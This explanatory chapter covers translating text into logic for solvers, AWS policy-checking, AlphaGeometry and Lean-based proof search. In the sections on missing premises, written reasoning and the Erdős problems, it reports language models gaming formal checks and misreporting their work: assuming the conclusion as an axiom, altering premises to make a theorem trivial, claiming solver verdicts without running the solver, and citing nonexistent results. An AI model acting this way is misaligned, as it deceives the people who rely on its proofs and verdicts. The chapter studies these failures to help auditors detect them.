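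An auditor who has no concept labels can train several networks on the same answers and compare the concepts they learn. If the networks get every answer right but disagree about which concept an image shows, at least one has learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concepts are right, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

Developers can run some checks before training a network. The tool countrss estimates how many wrong mappings a task allows, and the answer set program in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* checks whether there are any. These checks also matter for formal verification. An engineer might prove that a car always stops for a pedestrian, but the proof would cover only what the network classifies as a pedestrian, much as a machine-checked proof in mathematics covers only the formal statement.

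If the audit shows that the network has consistently swapped two concepts, an engineer can exchange their names and keep the network. Renaming can't repair a network that has merged pedestrians with red lights, because its output doesn't distinguish between them.

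## Translating text into logic for a solver

A language model that translates text into logic can make the same kind of mistake as the self-driving car's network. It can supply a false premise, from which the rules correctly derive a wrong answer. The mistake is easier to find here because a person can compare the model's formulas with the original sentences. Researchers call this kind of translation "formalization", and a formal statement that doesn't mean what the original meant is a "misformalization".

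Text is usually translated into first-order logic, which has names for individuals, predicates for their properties and relations, and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). Solvers are reliable but accept only exact input. According to the survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), translating a multi-step problem for a solver can work better than asking a language model for the answer.

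### From a refund policy to a verdict

Suppose a concert hall has the policy "Tickets are refundable if bought at least 14 days before the concert, and not otherwise." Dana bought a ticket 20 days before the concert. Is it refundable?

1. The language model chooses a vocabulary: Days(x) for how many days before the concert someone bought ticket x, Refundable(x), and d for Dana's ticket.
2. It writes the premises, ∀x (Refundable(x) ↔ Days(x) ≥ 14) and Days(d) = 20, where ↔ means "if and only if". The statement to test is Refundable(d).
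3. A program checks that the formulas are well formed. If the model has left out a bracket, the program sends back an error message and the model tries again.
4. The solver looks for a way to make the premises true while the ticket is refundable, and then for a way to make them true while it is not.

The verdict depends on the two searches in the last step:

| Can the premises hold if the ticket is refundable? | Can they hold if it is not? | Verdict |
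|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| No | No | The premises contradict each other |

Since 20 ≥ 14, the premises can't hold if the ticket is not refundable, so the verdict is "true".

Suppose the model wrongly translates "at least" as "at most" and writes Days(x) ≤ 14. The formula is well formed, so step 3 raises no error. Since 20 is more than 14, the solver produces a valid proof that Dana's ticket is not refundable, and Dana loses the refund.

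The same mistake can also leave the verdict unchanged. If Dana had bought the ticket exactly 14 days before the concert, both versions of the rule would give "true", and the error would stay in the rule base until a customer with a different date came along.

### Logic-LM and LINC

Two systems from 2023 established this design. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) can translate into several formal languages and includes the repair loop. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) had the model translate each problem ten times, ran every translation through a theorem prover, and took the most common verdict.

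LINC was tested on two sets of puzzles. ProofWriter uses short, computer-generated sentences, with about 19 premises per question. GPT-4 with LINC got 98.3% of these questions right, 26 points more than when it wrote out its reasoning in English. FOLIO uses more varied sentences written by human experts, with about five premises per question. On FOLIO, GPT-4 scored 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% with written reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

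The solver seems to have produced the gain, since models that wrote formulas but worked out the answer themselves did no better than when they answered directly. A solver also handles long chains of inference and irrelevant premises, both common in ProofWriter. On FOLIO, where translation is the harder part, LINC missed more of the conclusions that were definitely true or false than the other method did, but was right more often when it gave a definite verdict.

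### How many errors come from translation

Some bad translations do not run. In the LINC experiments, 13% of GPT-4's translations had syntax errors, as did 38% of those from StarCoder+, a much smaller model. The repair loop addresses these errors, but a translation that runs and means the wrong thing produces no error message for the loop to use. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) therefore follows the common practice of reporting both how many translations run and how many of those lead to the right answer.

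Small translation errors can change the solver's verdict. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives two examples. A model may drop a "for all", or it may write "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, which the solver treats as unrelated predicates. In one of LINC's failures, the model translated the description of a man as a Nazi German politician into a single predicate, NaziGermanPolitician, so the solver couldn't establish that he was German.

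If the solver is correct, every wrong verdict must come from the formulas or from an error in the answer key. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Hypothesis to Premises*, therefore used the share of right verdicts as a measure of translation accuracy:

| Dataset | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| LogicalDeduction (ordering puzzles) | 96.0% | 89.6% |
| ProntoQA (computer-generated) | 90.5% | 87.8% |
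| ProofWriter (computer-generated) | 83.4% | 82.1% |
| FOLIO (written by experts) | 73.8% | 72.5% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 43.0% | 40.4% |

Accuracy falls as the language becomes more varied and leaves more of the logic implicit. Both models are now old. In a 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 83% accuracy across nine other benchmarks with one translation per problem, and the smaller Qwen3-32B reached 54%.

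Errors in answer keys make such figures less certain. Olausson and colleagues found errors in 22 of the 204 FOLIO problems they had planned to use. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate problems and prove the answers in Lean. Another language model reviewed 124 answers that had a valid proof but disagreed with the key, and it rated the translation faithful in 95 of them (77%). A conclusion validly proved from faithful premises does follow from them, so in each of the 95 cases the key is wrong, the premises contradict each other, the text allows two readings, or the reviewing model missed a mistranslation. Kim and colleagues found examples of each.

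### Right verdicts from wrong translations

Counting wrong verdicts also misses translations like the one for a ticket bought exactly 14 days ahead. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied translations that gave the expected verdict but were not equivalent to a reference translation. Two translations are equivalent if each implies the other, which a solver can check. Of their benchmark's 950 translations, 260 gave the right verdict without being equivalent. That share depends on how they assembled the benchmark, so it does not show how often this happens in practice.

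In ordinary use, there is no reference translation to compare with. Singh and colleagues trained a language model to judge a translation from only the formulas and the original text. They scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen equivalent translation above a non-equivalent one, so guessing scores 0.5. Their model scored 0.96, and agreement among five attempts scored 0.86. The verdict alone scored exactly 0.5, as it must when both translations lead to the same verdict.

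On a smaller set, translating the formulas back into English for comparison scored only 0.58. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett use a version of this method on two Texas legal codes. They translate a law into logic, translate the result back into English, translate that into logic again, and use a solver to compare the two formal versions. If the versions disagree, there is a mistake somewhere, but agreement is weaker evidence because a mistake in the first translation can carry through the other two. The formula with ≤ would be translated back as "at most 14 days", which the model would then correctly translate as ≤ again.

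On a set of disputed translations, the model trained by Singh and colleagues was good at predicting equivalence to the reference (0.91) but much worse at predicting whether a panel of language models would accept the translation as a fair reading of the text (0.68). For an ambiguous sentence, the reference is only one person's reading. A complete system built around the trained model raised accuracy from 65.5% to 76.8%, but 9.3 of those 11.3 points came simply from taking a vote among five translations.

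### Premises that nobody wrote down

Ordinary text leaves out what everyone knows. In an example from *LINC*, the premises are that people gain knowledge when they read a book and that Harry read the book *Walden*. The prover returned "uncertain" on whether Harry gained knowledge, because no premise established that Harry is a person. The printed translation also omits the fact that *Walden* is a book, although the original text included it.

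Abduction can fill such gaps. Let the premises be the theory T and "Harry gained knowledge" the observation O. If Δ = {Harry is a person, *Walden* is a book}, then O follows from T and Δ, which don't contradict each other. But the driver in the silent car example knew that the engine was silent, whereas nobody yet knows whether Harry gained knowledge, so finding Δ shows only that the conclusion is true if Δ is. A search for the opposite answer would also succeed, for example by assuming that Harry is a parrot and that only people gain knowledge. A person has to decide which assumptions are reasonable, so the system should list them with its answer, as in "Harry gained knowledge, assuming that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book."

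Restricting what a program may assume matters here too. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, the model had to translate the text first and then prove the answer without changing the axioms in its translation. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs, typically after earlier attempts at a proof had failed. Of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, GPT-5 assumed the conclusion in 59, added common knowledge in 17, and added claims with no basis in either the text or common sense in 13. When the models translated and proved in one pass, they rarely added such axioms and usually reported failure instead, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

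GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 handled a gap in one problem differently. The text said where an event was held and that someone had won at that place, and the question was whether they had won at that event. A proof needs a rule connecting a win at the place to a win at the event. GPT-5 translated the text accurately, could not prove the conclusion, and added it as an axiom, though it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 changed the premise to a win at the event, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its written reasoning included a remark that this reading would make the theorem trivial. Comparing the axioms before and after the proof reveals GPT-5's addition but not DeepSeek-R1's change, which was already in the first version. If a system proposed the connecting rule openly, a reader could object that a place can host more than one event.

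Some systems add background knowledge on purpose. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* describes one such system, NL2FOL, which checks arguments for fallacies. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models translating legal texts added obligations and assumptions about harm that had no basis in the source. The solver treats both sensible and invented additions as premises, so an auditor can only tell them apart if the system marks which formulas came from the text.

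### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a version of this design for checking chatbots against company policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by its developers An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the system. It translates the policy once, so people can correct the rules before the company uses them, whereas Logic-LM and LINC translate the background rules again for every question. When the chatbot answers a customer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. By default, the system goes ahead only if all three translations agree. A solver compares the formulas themselves, so it can catch disagreements that don't affect the verdict, while LINC's vote compares only verdicts.

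An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50, with 25% off in the low season and a 40% discount for seniors. Visitors may pay part of the fee with credits, which cost $0.60 for each dollar of value, but using them caps the discount at 25%. The park also adds a $10 fee for processing the discount and a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough in the low season, and it answers no. The total is $35.75 without credits, but the solver found that it is just under $35.34 with 15 credits. The system therefore reported that the chatbot's answer was consistent with the policy but did not follow from it, and gave both calculations. Two Claude models had accepted the answer, with plausible but flawed reasoning.

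When AWS released the product in August 2025, it advertised up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). The paper reports a soundness of 99.4%, defined as the share of all decisions in which the system did not approve a wrong answer, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%. The system's accuracy by the usual definition, the share of answers classified correctly, was 42.4%.

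The test used 563 answers to questions about policy documents, with three runs each. Nobody had corrected the automatically translated policies:

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
| AWS, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 98.0% |
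| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% |

LINC failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 decisions, Logic-LM in 1,149 and AWS's system in five. About 6% of the answers that AWS's system approved were wrong, compared with 7% for Claude, but Claude approved nearly four times as many correct answers. Most of AWS's advantage in soundness therefore comes from approving fewer answers. This may suit a bank that would rather send a customer to a human than promise the wrong interest rate, but the bank would have to deal with many correct answers being rejected. The chatbot can revise some rejected answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, although AWS's system itself decided which answers to approve.

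In a small test on Ryanair's refund policy, human review of the rules took several hours and improved the results. Wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. One problem was an exception that appeared far from its rule. The policy begins by refusing refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later allows refunds for passengers who were denied boarding by the airline. The automatic translation had made both into strict rules, which contradicted each other when a passenger was denied boarding. The system flagged the contradiction and listed the two rules.

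In June 2026 the company automated some of this work with a tool that identifies the changes a policy needs to pass the customer's tests (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). The risk is similar to that of reasoning shortcuts, because several sets of rules can pass the same tests and only some of them match the policy.

The system also checks only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim they can submit homework late. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the system may approve the claim.

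### The solver's derivation and the model's written reasoning

A language model can also answer a question directly and write out its reasoning in English, but the reasoning sometimes doesn't match the answer. In *LINC*, GPT-4 wrote that there was no evidence that platypuses were reptiles, then answered "false" although the premises left the matter open. Kim and colleagues describe a question about a design by Max, which DeepSeek-R1 interpreted as a design that Max adores. Its reasoning concluded "uncertain" but it answered "true", and the answer key had "false". *Know Your Limits* reports a recurring and more misleading failure, in which models presented a verdict as the solver's without having run the code. When the researchers ran it, the solver returned a different verdict. An auditor should therefore take the verdict from the solver's log.

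Readers can catch such mismatches by comparing the reasoning with the answer or rerunning the code. Omissions are harder to detect, because the text may be coherent even when it leaves out what decided the answer. An experimenter can test for them by adding a hint to the question, such as "the manager thinks this ticket isn't refundable". If the hint changes the answer but the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is not faithful. Stan and colleagues list measuring this causal faithfulness at scale as an open problem in the field.

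The solver's derivation is faithful, like the lamp program's. The solver receives only the formulas, so the manager's opinion can't affect its steps directly. The opinion could change the verdict only by making the language model write a different formula, such as one with ≤ in place of ≥, and that formula would be in the record.

However, the record begins with the formulas and doesn't show why the model wrote them. Any comment the model adds to justify its choice is written reasoning again, and may leave out the manager's opinion. An auditor can still see that ≤ does not mean "at least" without knowing why the model wrote it. That comparison takes a few seconds for the concert hall's policy, but when An and colleagues ran their system on a 274-page document, it produced 1,467 rules to check.

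## Geometry programs in which a network suggests constructions and rules complete the proof

In AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's program for plane geometry, the language model only suggests points to add to the diagram. People write the problem in a formal language, and a rule engine makes all the deductions. The language model is therefore less likely to introduce a false premise than one that translates a refund policy for a solver. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, tested the program on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students.

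### How one added point completes a proof

Suppose triangle ABC has two equal sides, AB and AC, and the program has to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine uses forward chaining on if-then rules like those in the lamp example. One rule is that if the three sides of two triangles match, their angles match too.

1. The engine derives what it can from AB = AC. The diagram contains only one triangle, so the engine has nothing to compare it with and stalls.
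2. The language model receives the problem and suggests a new point, D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine adds the facts that come with D, which are that BD = DC and that D is on the line BC.
4. The diagram now contains the triangles ABD and ACD. AB equals AC, BD equals DC, and both triangles have the side AD, so angle ABD equals angle ACD.
5. Because D is on BC, these are also the angles of the original triangle at B and C, which completes the proof.

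Trinh and colleagues use this example because it is simple. The real program would not need D, since the theorem is already one of its rules, according to a list in the Lean Prover Community forum discussion *AlphaGeometry doesn't have a secure foundation* (2025).

A second part of the engine does algebra with angles, lengths and ratios. It gives every line a direction, s, so that "angle ABC equals angle XYZ" becomes s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ). It then looks for what follows from all these equations together. For example, if a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, then a + c equals both 2b and 2d, so b = d.

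Olympiad problems often need several added points, so the program explores many combinations at once. In each round, the model makes 32 suggestions for each partial solution. The program keeps the 512 that the model rates as most probable and continues for up to 16 rounds. Once it has a proof, it reruns the engine without some of the added points to find which ones the proof needs.

### Training problems that nobody wrote

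Very few geometry proofs exist in machine-readable form, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. They drew nearly a billion random sets of premises and had the engine derive everything it could from each. Every derived fact can serve as a theorem, with its derivation as the proof.

To teach the model to add points, the program looks for points that a proof uses but the theorem doesn't mention. Suppose a random diagram contains a triangle ABC, the points D and E where the altitudes from B and C meet the opposite sides, and the point H where those altitudes cross. The engine uses D and E to derive that AH is perpendicular to BC. Stating the theorem requires only A, B, C and H, so the program leaves D and E out of the training problem and starts the solution by adding them.

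This process produced 100 million different theorems, about 9 million of which had proofs with added points. None of the olympiad problems in the test was among the 100 million. The network, small by current standards at 151 million parameters, trained first on all the proofs and then on the 9 million with added points.

### What each part of AlphaGeometry contributed

The test consisted of the 30 problems from the IMO since 2000 that the program's language could express:

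| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules only | 7 |
| Rules and algebra | 14 |
| Rules, algebra and points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Rules, algebra and hand-written heuristics for adding points | 18 |
| Rules, algebra and AlphaGeometry's network | **25** |

An average gold medallist would have solved 25.9 problems, counting partial marks as fractions. One hand-written heuristic applies when OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, and it extends AO beyond O by its own length. The heuristics ran on 250 processors for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computing power.

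The program therefore solved 11 more problems with the network than with the engine alone, and seven more than with the heuristics. It still solved 21 when the network had only a fifth of its training data, and also when the search kept 8 partial solutions instead of 512. On 231 mostly easier problems, it did only slightly better with the network (98.7% solved) than with the heuristics (92.2%).

### AlphaGeometry2

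Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, extended AlphaGeometry's formal language to cover moving points and linear equations between angles or lengths. They also rewrote the deduction engine, which cut its running time on a set of 25 problems from about 20 minutes to 3.4 seconds. Several language models based on Google's Gemini, trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems, now search in parallel. When the engine proves a fact about the original diagram in one search, the other searches can use it.

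The new test covered every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, written as 50 formal problems. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42, compared with 27 for the original program, 16 for the new engine alone and 40.9 for an average gold medallist. It also solved 20 of 30 especially hard problems that experts had proposed for the IMO but that never appeared in the competition.

### Comparable scores without a network

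Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsun published in 1978, replaces geometry with algebra and needs no added points. For the isosceles triangle, put B at (0, 0), C at (1, 0) and A at (x, y). The premise AB = AC becomes x² + y² = (x − 1)² + y², which simplifies to

2x − 1 = 0.

The base angles have the tangents y/x and y/(1 − x). Setting these equal gives

y(1 − 2x) = 0.

The left side of the second equation is −y times the left side of the first, so it is zero whenever the premise holds. For harder theorems, the method eliminates variables one at a time and checks whether anything is left over. In principle, it can decide any theorem whose premises and conclusion are equations, but the polynomials can become too large for a computer's memory.

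Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved 10 of their 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, repeated the test on a laptop and found that the method solved 15, although their software could not express four of the problems. It solved 14 of those 15 within five seconds each. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21, three more than the engine solved with hand-written heuristics. Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed.

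*MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses algebra programs to find multipliers like −y, and the proof assistant Lean then checks that the equations match. A machine can check these proofs easily, but people can't read them as geometry. Without the algebra programs, one version of the system proved 29 of 231 statements instead of 73.

Other researchers kept the idea of adding points but changed how the program chooses them. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, built an engine about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and first added points at random. They then wrote HAGeo, which calculates coordinates for the diagram and favours points with some striking property, such as a midpoint that happens to lie on an existing circle. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Proposing and solving olympiad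 geometry with guided tree search*, built TongGeometry, which uses one network to suggest points and another to estimate how far each attempt is from a proof. These are the results on the same 30 problems:

| System | Who or what chooses the points | Engine alone | With added points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Network | 14 | 25 |
| Duan and colleagues' baseline | Chance | 15 | 25 |
| HAGeo | Numerical heuristics | 15 | 28 |
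| AlphaGeometry2 | Several networks | 15 | **30** |
| TongGeometry | Two networks | 18 | **30** |

Random points equalled AlphaGeometry's score, given a fast engine and up to 4,096 attempts per problem. AlphaGeometry2 also relies heavily on trying many suggestions. When its language models gave only their most probable answer, with no search, they solved 2 of the 26 problems that need added points. With 32 varied answers, they solved 9. One model with a full search solved 27 of the 50 problems after 250 training steps, as many as the original AlphaGeometry. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) solved 22 of the 30 problems after training on 100,000 synthetic problems instead of 100 million, though it started from a larger network that had already been trained on some mathematics.

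The choice of points does matter. On 409 problems graded by difficulty, Duan and colleagues solved 50% with random points and 64% with points chosen by HAGeo, using the same engine and 2,048 attempts for each. AlphaGeometry solved 43%, but with a much smaller search than in its original test. Of the 65 hardest problems, HAGeo solved six, while random points and AlphaGeometry each solved two.

The best evidence for networks comes from 225 further olympiad problems, of which TongGeometry solved 101 with its rules alone and 183 with its networks. These problems came from the collection that had guided the generation of its training data, which may have helped. Zhang and colleagues did not try random points or HAGeo's heuristics in the same engine, and those methods might also have solved some of the 82 extra problems. The evidence so far suggests that a good network greatly reduces searching,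 but that most of the 30 original problems can be solved without one.

### Is suggesting a construction abduction?

In the car example, the program looked for assumptions that would make the observations follow from its theory. AlphaGeometry works similarly. When the engine can't derive the theorem, the model suggests a construction that might let it do so. AlphaGeometry2's models also receive a list of the extra facts that would follow if the theorem were true, so they can work back from the goal.

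The construction "D is the midpoint of BC" is always possible because every segment has a midpoint, whereas an abductive hypothesis such as "the fuse is blown" can be false. Adding D assumes nothing new about the triangle, so the finished proof rests on the original premises alone. Abduction in the strict sense would add a premise and so change the theorem. *Automated Completion of Statements and Proofs in Synthetic Geometry* (2024) describes a program that searches for missing premises that would make a conjecture provable. If the problem stated only that ABC is a triangle and asked for a proof that its base angles are equal, a suitable missing premise would be AB = AC, which is false for most triangles.

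The only uncertainty about D is whether it will help. In Peirce's terms, the model proposes that D is worth trying, and the engine tries it. AlphaGeometry2 can also make a guess that might be false. Suppose two lines cross at X, and the goal is to prove that X lies on a circle. The model can suggest a new point X′ where the first line meets the circle. This is useful only if X and X′ are the same point, so the engine must prove that X′ is also on the second line before treating them as one.

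Suggesting a construction is therefore like generating a hypothesis, but the program then uses deduction instead of selecting the best hypothesis. This avoids the "best of a bad lot" problem. If every suggestion is useless, the geometry program returns no proof, whereas the car program identified an intact fuse as the fault.

### Where the design breaks

AlphaGeometry's language could express 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and AlphaGeometry2's can express 88%. The rest involve solid geometry, inequalities, nonlinear equations or an unspecified number of points. Six of the eight problems that AlphaGeometry2 failed to solve were in this group. The other two call for techniques that its engine lacks, such as inversion, which can turn circles into lines. In theory the engine could solve these two without such techniques, but it would need longer proofs and more added points.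 General language models don't need problems to be stated in a specialized language. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts that systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO by writing their proofs in ordinary language.

A person or a language model also has to translate each problem into the program's formal language. Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 problems that AlphaGeometry2's language could express. Even a careful translation can leave something out. One problem from 2004 requires a proof that a point P lies between B and C, but the version given to AlphaGeometry required only a proof that P is on the line through them. The engine's record of premises showed that the proof never used one of the conditions, so the program had found a more general theorem, though it had not proved that P lies between B and C.

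Some premises come from a drawing. The engine calculates coordinates for one example of the diagram and uses them to check, for instance, whether the corners of a triangle run clockwise. Another drawing that fits the same problem might give a different answer. According to *Newclid* (2024), a reimplementation of AlphaGeometry, the correctness of AlphaGeometry's proof of a 2009 problem depended on a random choice the software made. AlphaGeometry2 lists such checks in its proofs, so an auditor can at least see them. *Euclean* (2026) repeats a claim from the Lean forum that one of AlphaGeometry's rules is invalid, but the person who made the claim had already withdrawn it after realising they had misread the notation.

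Duan and colleagues found a different mistake in the published proof of a 2020 problem. One step works only if points M, N and E are on the same line, which no earlier step had proved. They therefore credit AlphaGeometry with solving 24 problems instead of 25. They suspect that a programming error caused the mistake, which they could find because the proof was readable.

Lean would reject a step like that, but it can't supply a condition that the translation omits. Shen and colleagues' system translates problems into Lean and then looks for either a proof or a counterexample. It found counterexamples to 14 of its translations of 43 past IMO problems. One translation allowed a "parallelogram" with all its corners on one line. After experts added the missing conditions, the system proved all 14. Experts also miss such gaps. In a larger set of 200 translations, a panel of three experts judged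 157 to be faithful, and the system then found counterexamples to 22 of those.

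## Finding formal proofs with a language model and a proof assistant

Lean, which checks the geometry proofs in Shen and colleagues' system, can handle almost any branch of mathematics. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Its users have since built a shared library, Mathlib, and *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains more than 267,000 theorems. A language model that writes Lean can attempt any theorem that somebody has stated in Lean, and nobody has to trust the model, because Lean checks the proof.

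### What Lean checks

This theorem states that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state that if m and n are each twice some number, then m + n is twice some number c. The rest is the proof, written as commands called tactics. The two `obtain` lines introduce a and b as names for the numbers that double to m and n. The last line uses a + b as c and proves the equation m + n = 2(a + b) with `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic.

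After each tactic, Lean updates its list of remaining goals, much as the backward-chaining program did for the lamp. The proof is complete when the list is empty. The tactic `sorry` closes a goal without proving it, so that people and programs can compile unfinished proofs.

Tactics can be complicated programs, but Lean does not rely on their being correct. Each tactic outputs part of a fully explicit proof, including each step of the arithmetic behind `omega`. Lean's kernel then checks that every step follows one of a few basic rules and that the complete proof establishes the stated theorem. If a bug in `omega` produced a faulty step, the kernel would reject the proof. Developers can add axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof, so a careful check includes listing them. Mathlib relies on three standard ones. A wrong result could still get through if the formal statement did not match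 the intended theorem or the kernel had a bug.

### Proposing, checking and revising

With a language model in charge of the proof, a short run on this theorem might go as follows:

1. The model receives the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof.
2. It writes a proof that proposes a × b for c.
3. Lean reports that `omega` could not prove m + n = 2(a × b), which is false when m and n are both 2.
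4. The model changes a × b to a + b, and Lean reports no errors.
5. A separate program confirms that the model has not altered the statement, left a `sorry` or added an axiom, and it replays the proof in the kernel.

Harder theorems need a plan as well as corrections. The model can write a sketch that proves the theorem from several lemmas, with the placeholder `sorry` standing in for each lemma's proof. Lean immediately checks whether the theorem follows from the lemmas, so a gap in the plan shows up before any work goes into proving them.

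*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest in which the median human score was 2 out of 120. The model proved none of them in Lean when it had 128 separate tries at each but no feedback, and all 12 when it ran inside the LEAP system. LEAP first tries to prove a goal directly, using Lean's error messages. If that fails, it splits the goal into lemmas, records them in a graph and repeats the process for each lemma. A lemma that appears in two plans needs only one proof.

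Lean can verify that a set of lemmas is enough to prove a theorem, but not whether the lemmas are any easier to prove than the theorem itself. LEAP therefore uses a language model to review each plan and reject those that make no progress.

The researchers also translated 60 olympiad-style problems into Lean:

| Task | 30 easier problems | 30 harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a proof in English (one try) | 55.2% | 17.6% |
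| Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a Lean proof (128 tries) | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro translates a correct English proof into Lean (128 tries) | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in LEAP | **83.3%** | **56.7%** |

The older model did far better in English with one attempt than the newer model did in Lean with 128. Giving the newer model a correct proof to translate did not change its score, so its main difficulty was probably writing valid Lean, which is where error messages help most.

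### AlphaProof and learning from success

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's earlier system, used Lean to train the network itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the training as a kind of game. The position is the current goal and the facts already proved, and a move is a tactic. The reward is 1 for a complete proof and 0 for anything else. AlphaProof used the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, in which a network guides a search through possible moves and then learns from the results. When a sequence of tactics completes a proof, training makes those tactics more probable in similar positions. Because Lean checks the proofs, nobody has to grade the attempts, and the network is never rewarded for an argument that only sounds right.

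AlphaProof needed an enormous number of problems to practise on, and people had written too few in Lean. A second network therefore translated problems from ordinary language into Lean, which gave AlphaProof 80 million, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Mistranslations do less harm here than in a system that answers questions, because proving the wrong theorem is still useful practice.

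With a reward of 0 or 1, the network learns nothing from a problem it never solves. So for each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants and trained only on those and the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with AlphaGeometry2, it reached silver-medal standard, the first time AI had performed at medal level in the contest.

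A cheap general-purpose model has since matched AlphaProof on one test. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research problems stated in Lean, includes a test set of 100 theorems that mathematicians have already proved informally. AlphaProof proved 50 of them. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same number for DeepSeek V4 Flash, run in a simple loop that cost at most about $0.30 per problem.

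### AlphaProof Nexus and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand open problems. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran their system, AlphaProof Nexus, on 353 of these problems that had already been stated in Lean. It proved nine results, two of them on questions that had been open for 56 years.

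Problem 125 is about adding numbers from two sets. Set A contains the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on), and set B contains those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question is whether, for all large N, the sums of a number from A and a number from B make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N.

A printed example of the system at work on this problem went roughly as follows:

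1. Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed that the answer was no and wrote a sketch with several lemmas.
2. It passed the lemmas to AlphaProof, which proved three that bounded the sizes of the sets but failed on the one containing the real difficulty.
3. Gemini split that lemma up. One part stated that some powers of 3 and 4 come very close to each other, and another that the sums leave a gap there.
4. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved everything that was left in less than three minutes.

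The gaps are easy to see in a small case, where the powers 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 are close together. The largest number in A below 243 is 121, and the largest in B below 256 is 85, so any sum is either at most 206 or at least 243. The full argument uses such near-matches repeatedly to thin out the sums until their share has no positive lower limit.

In the full version of AlphaProof Nexus, ten copies of the model share a pool of proof sketches and build on the most promising ones. Lean can't rank unfinished proofs because it only accepts or rejects them, so a cheaper language model compares the sketches with each other and gives them ratings like those used in chess.

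Each success cost a few hundred dollars, not counting failed searches. In a sample of failures, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the model often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that was the theorem slightly reworded, even when instructed not to. In several other sketches, the model left a lemma unproved and claimed it was an established result from the literature, but no such result existed. A reader might have believed the citation, but Lean still treated the lemma as unproved because it had only the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof.

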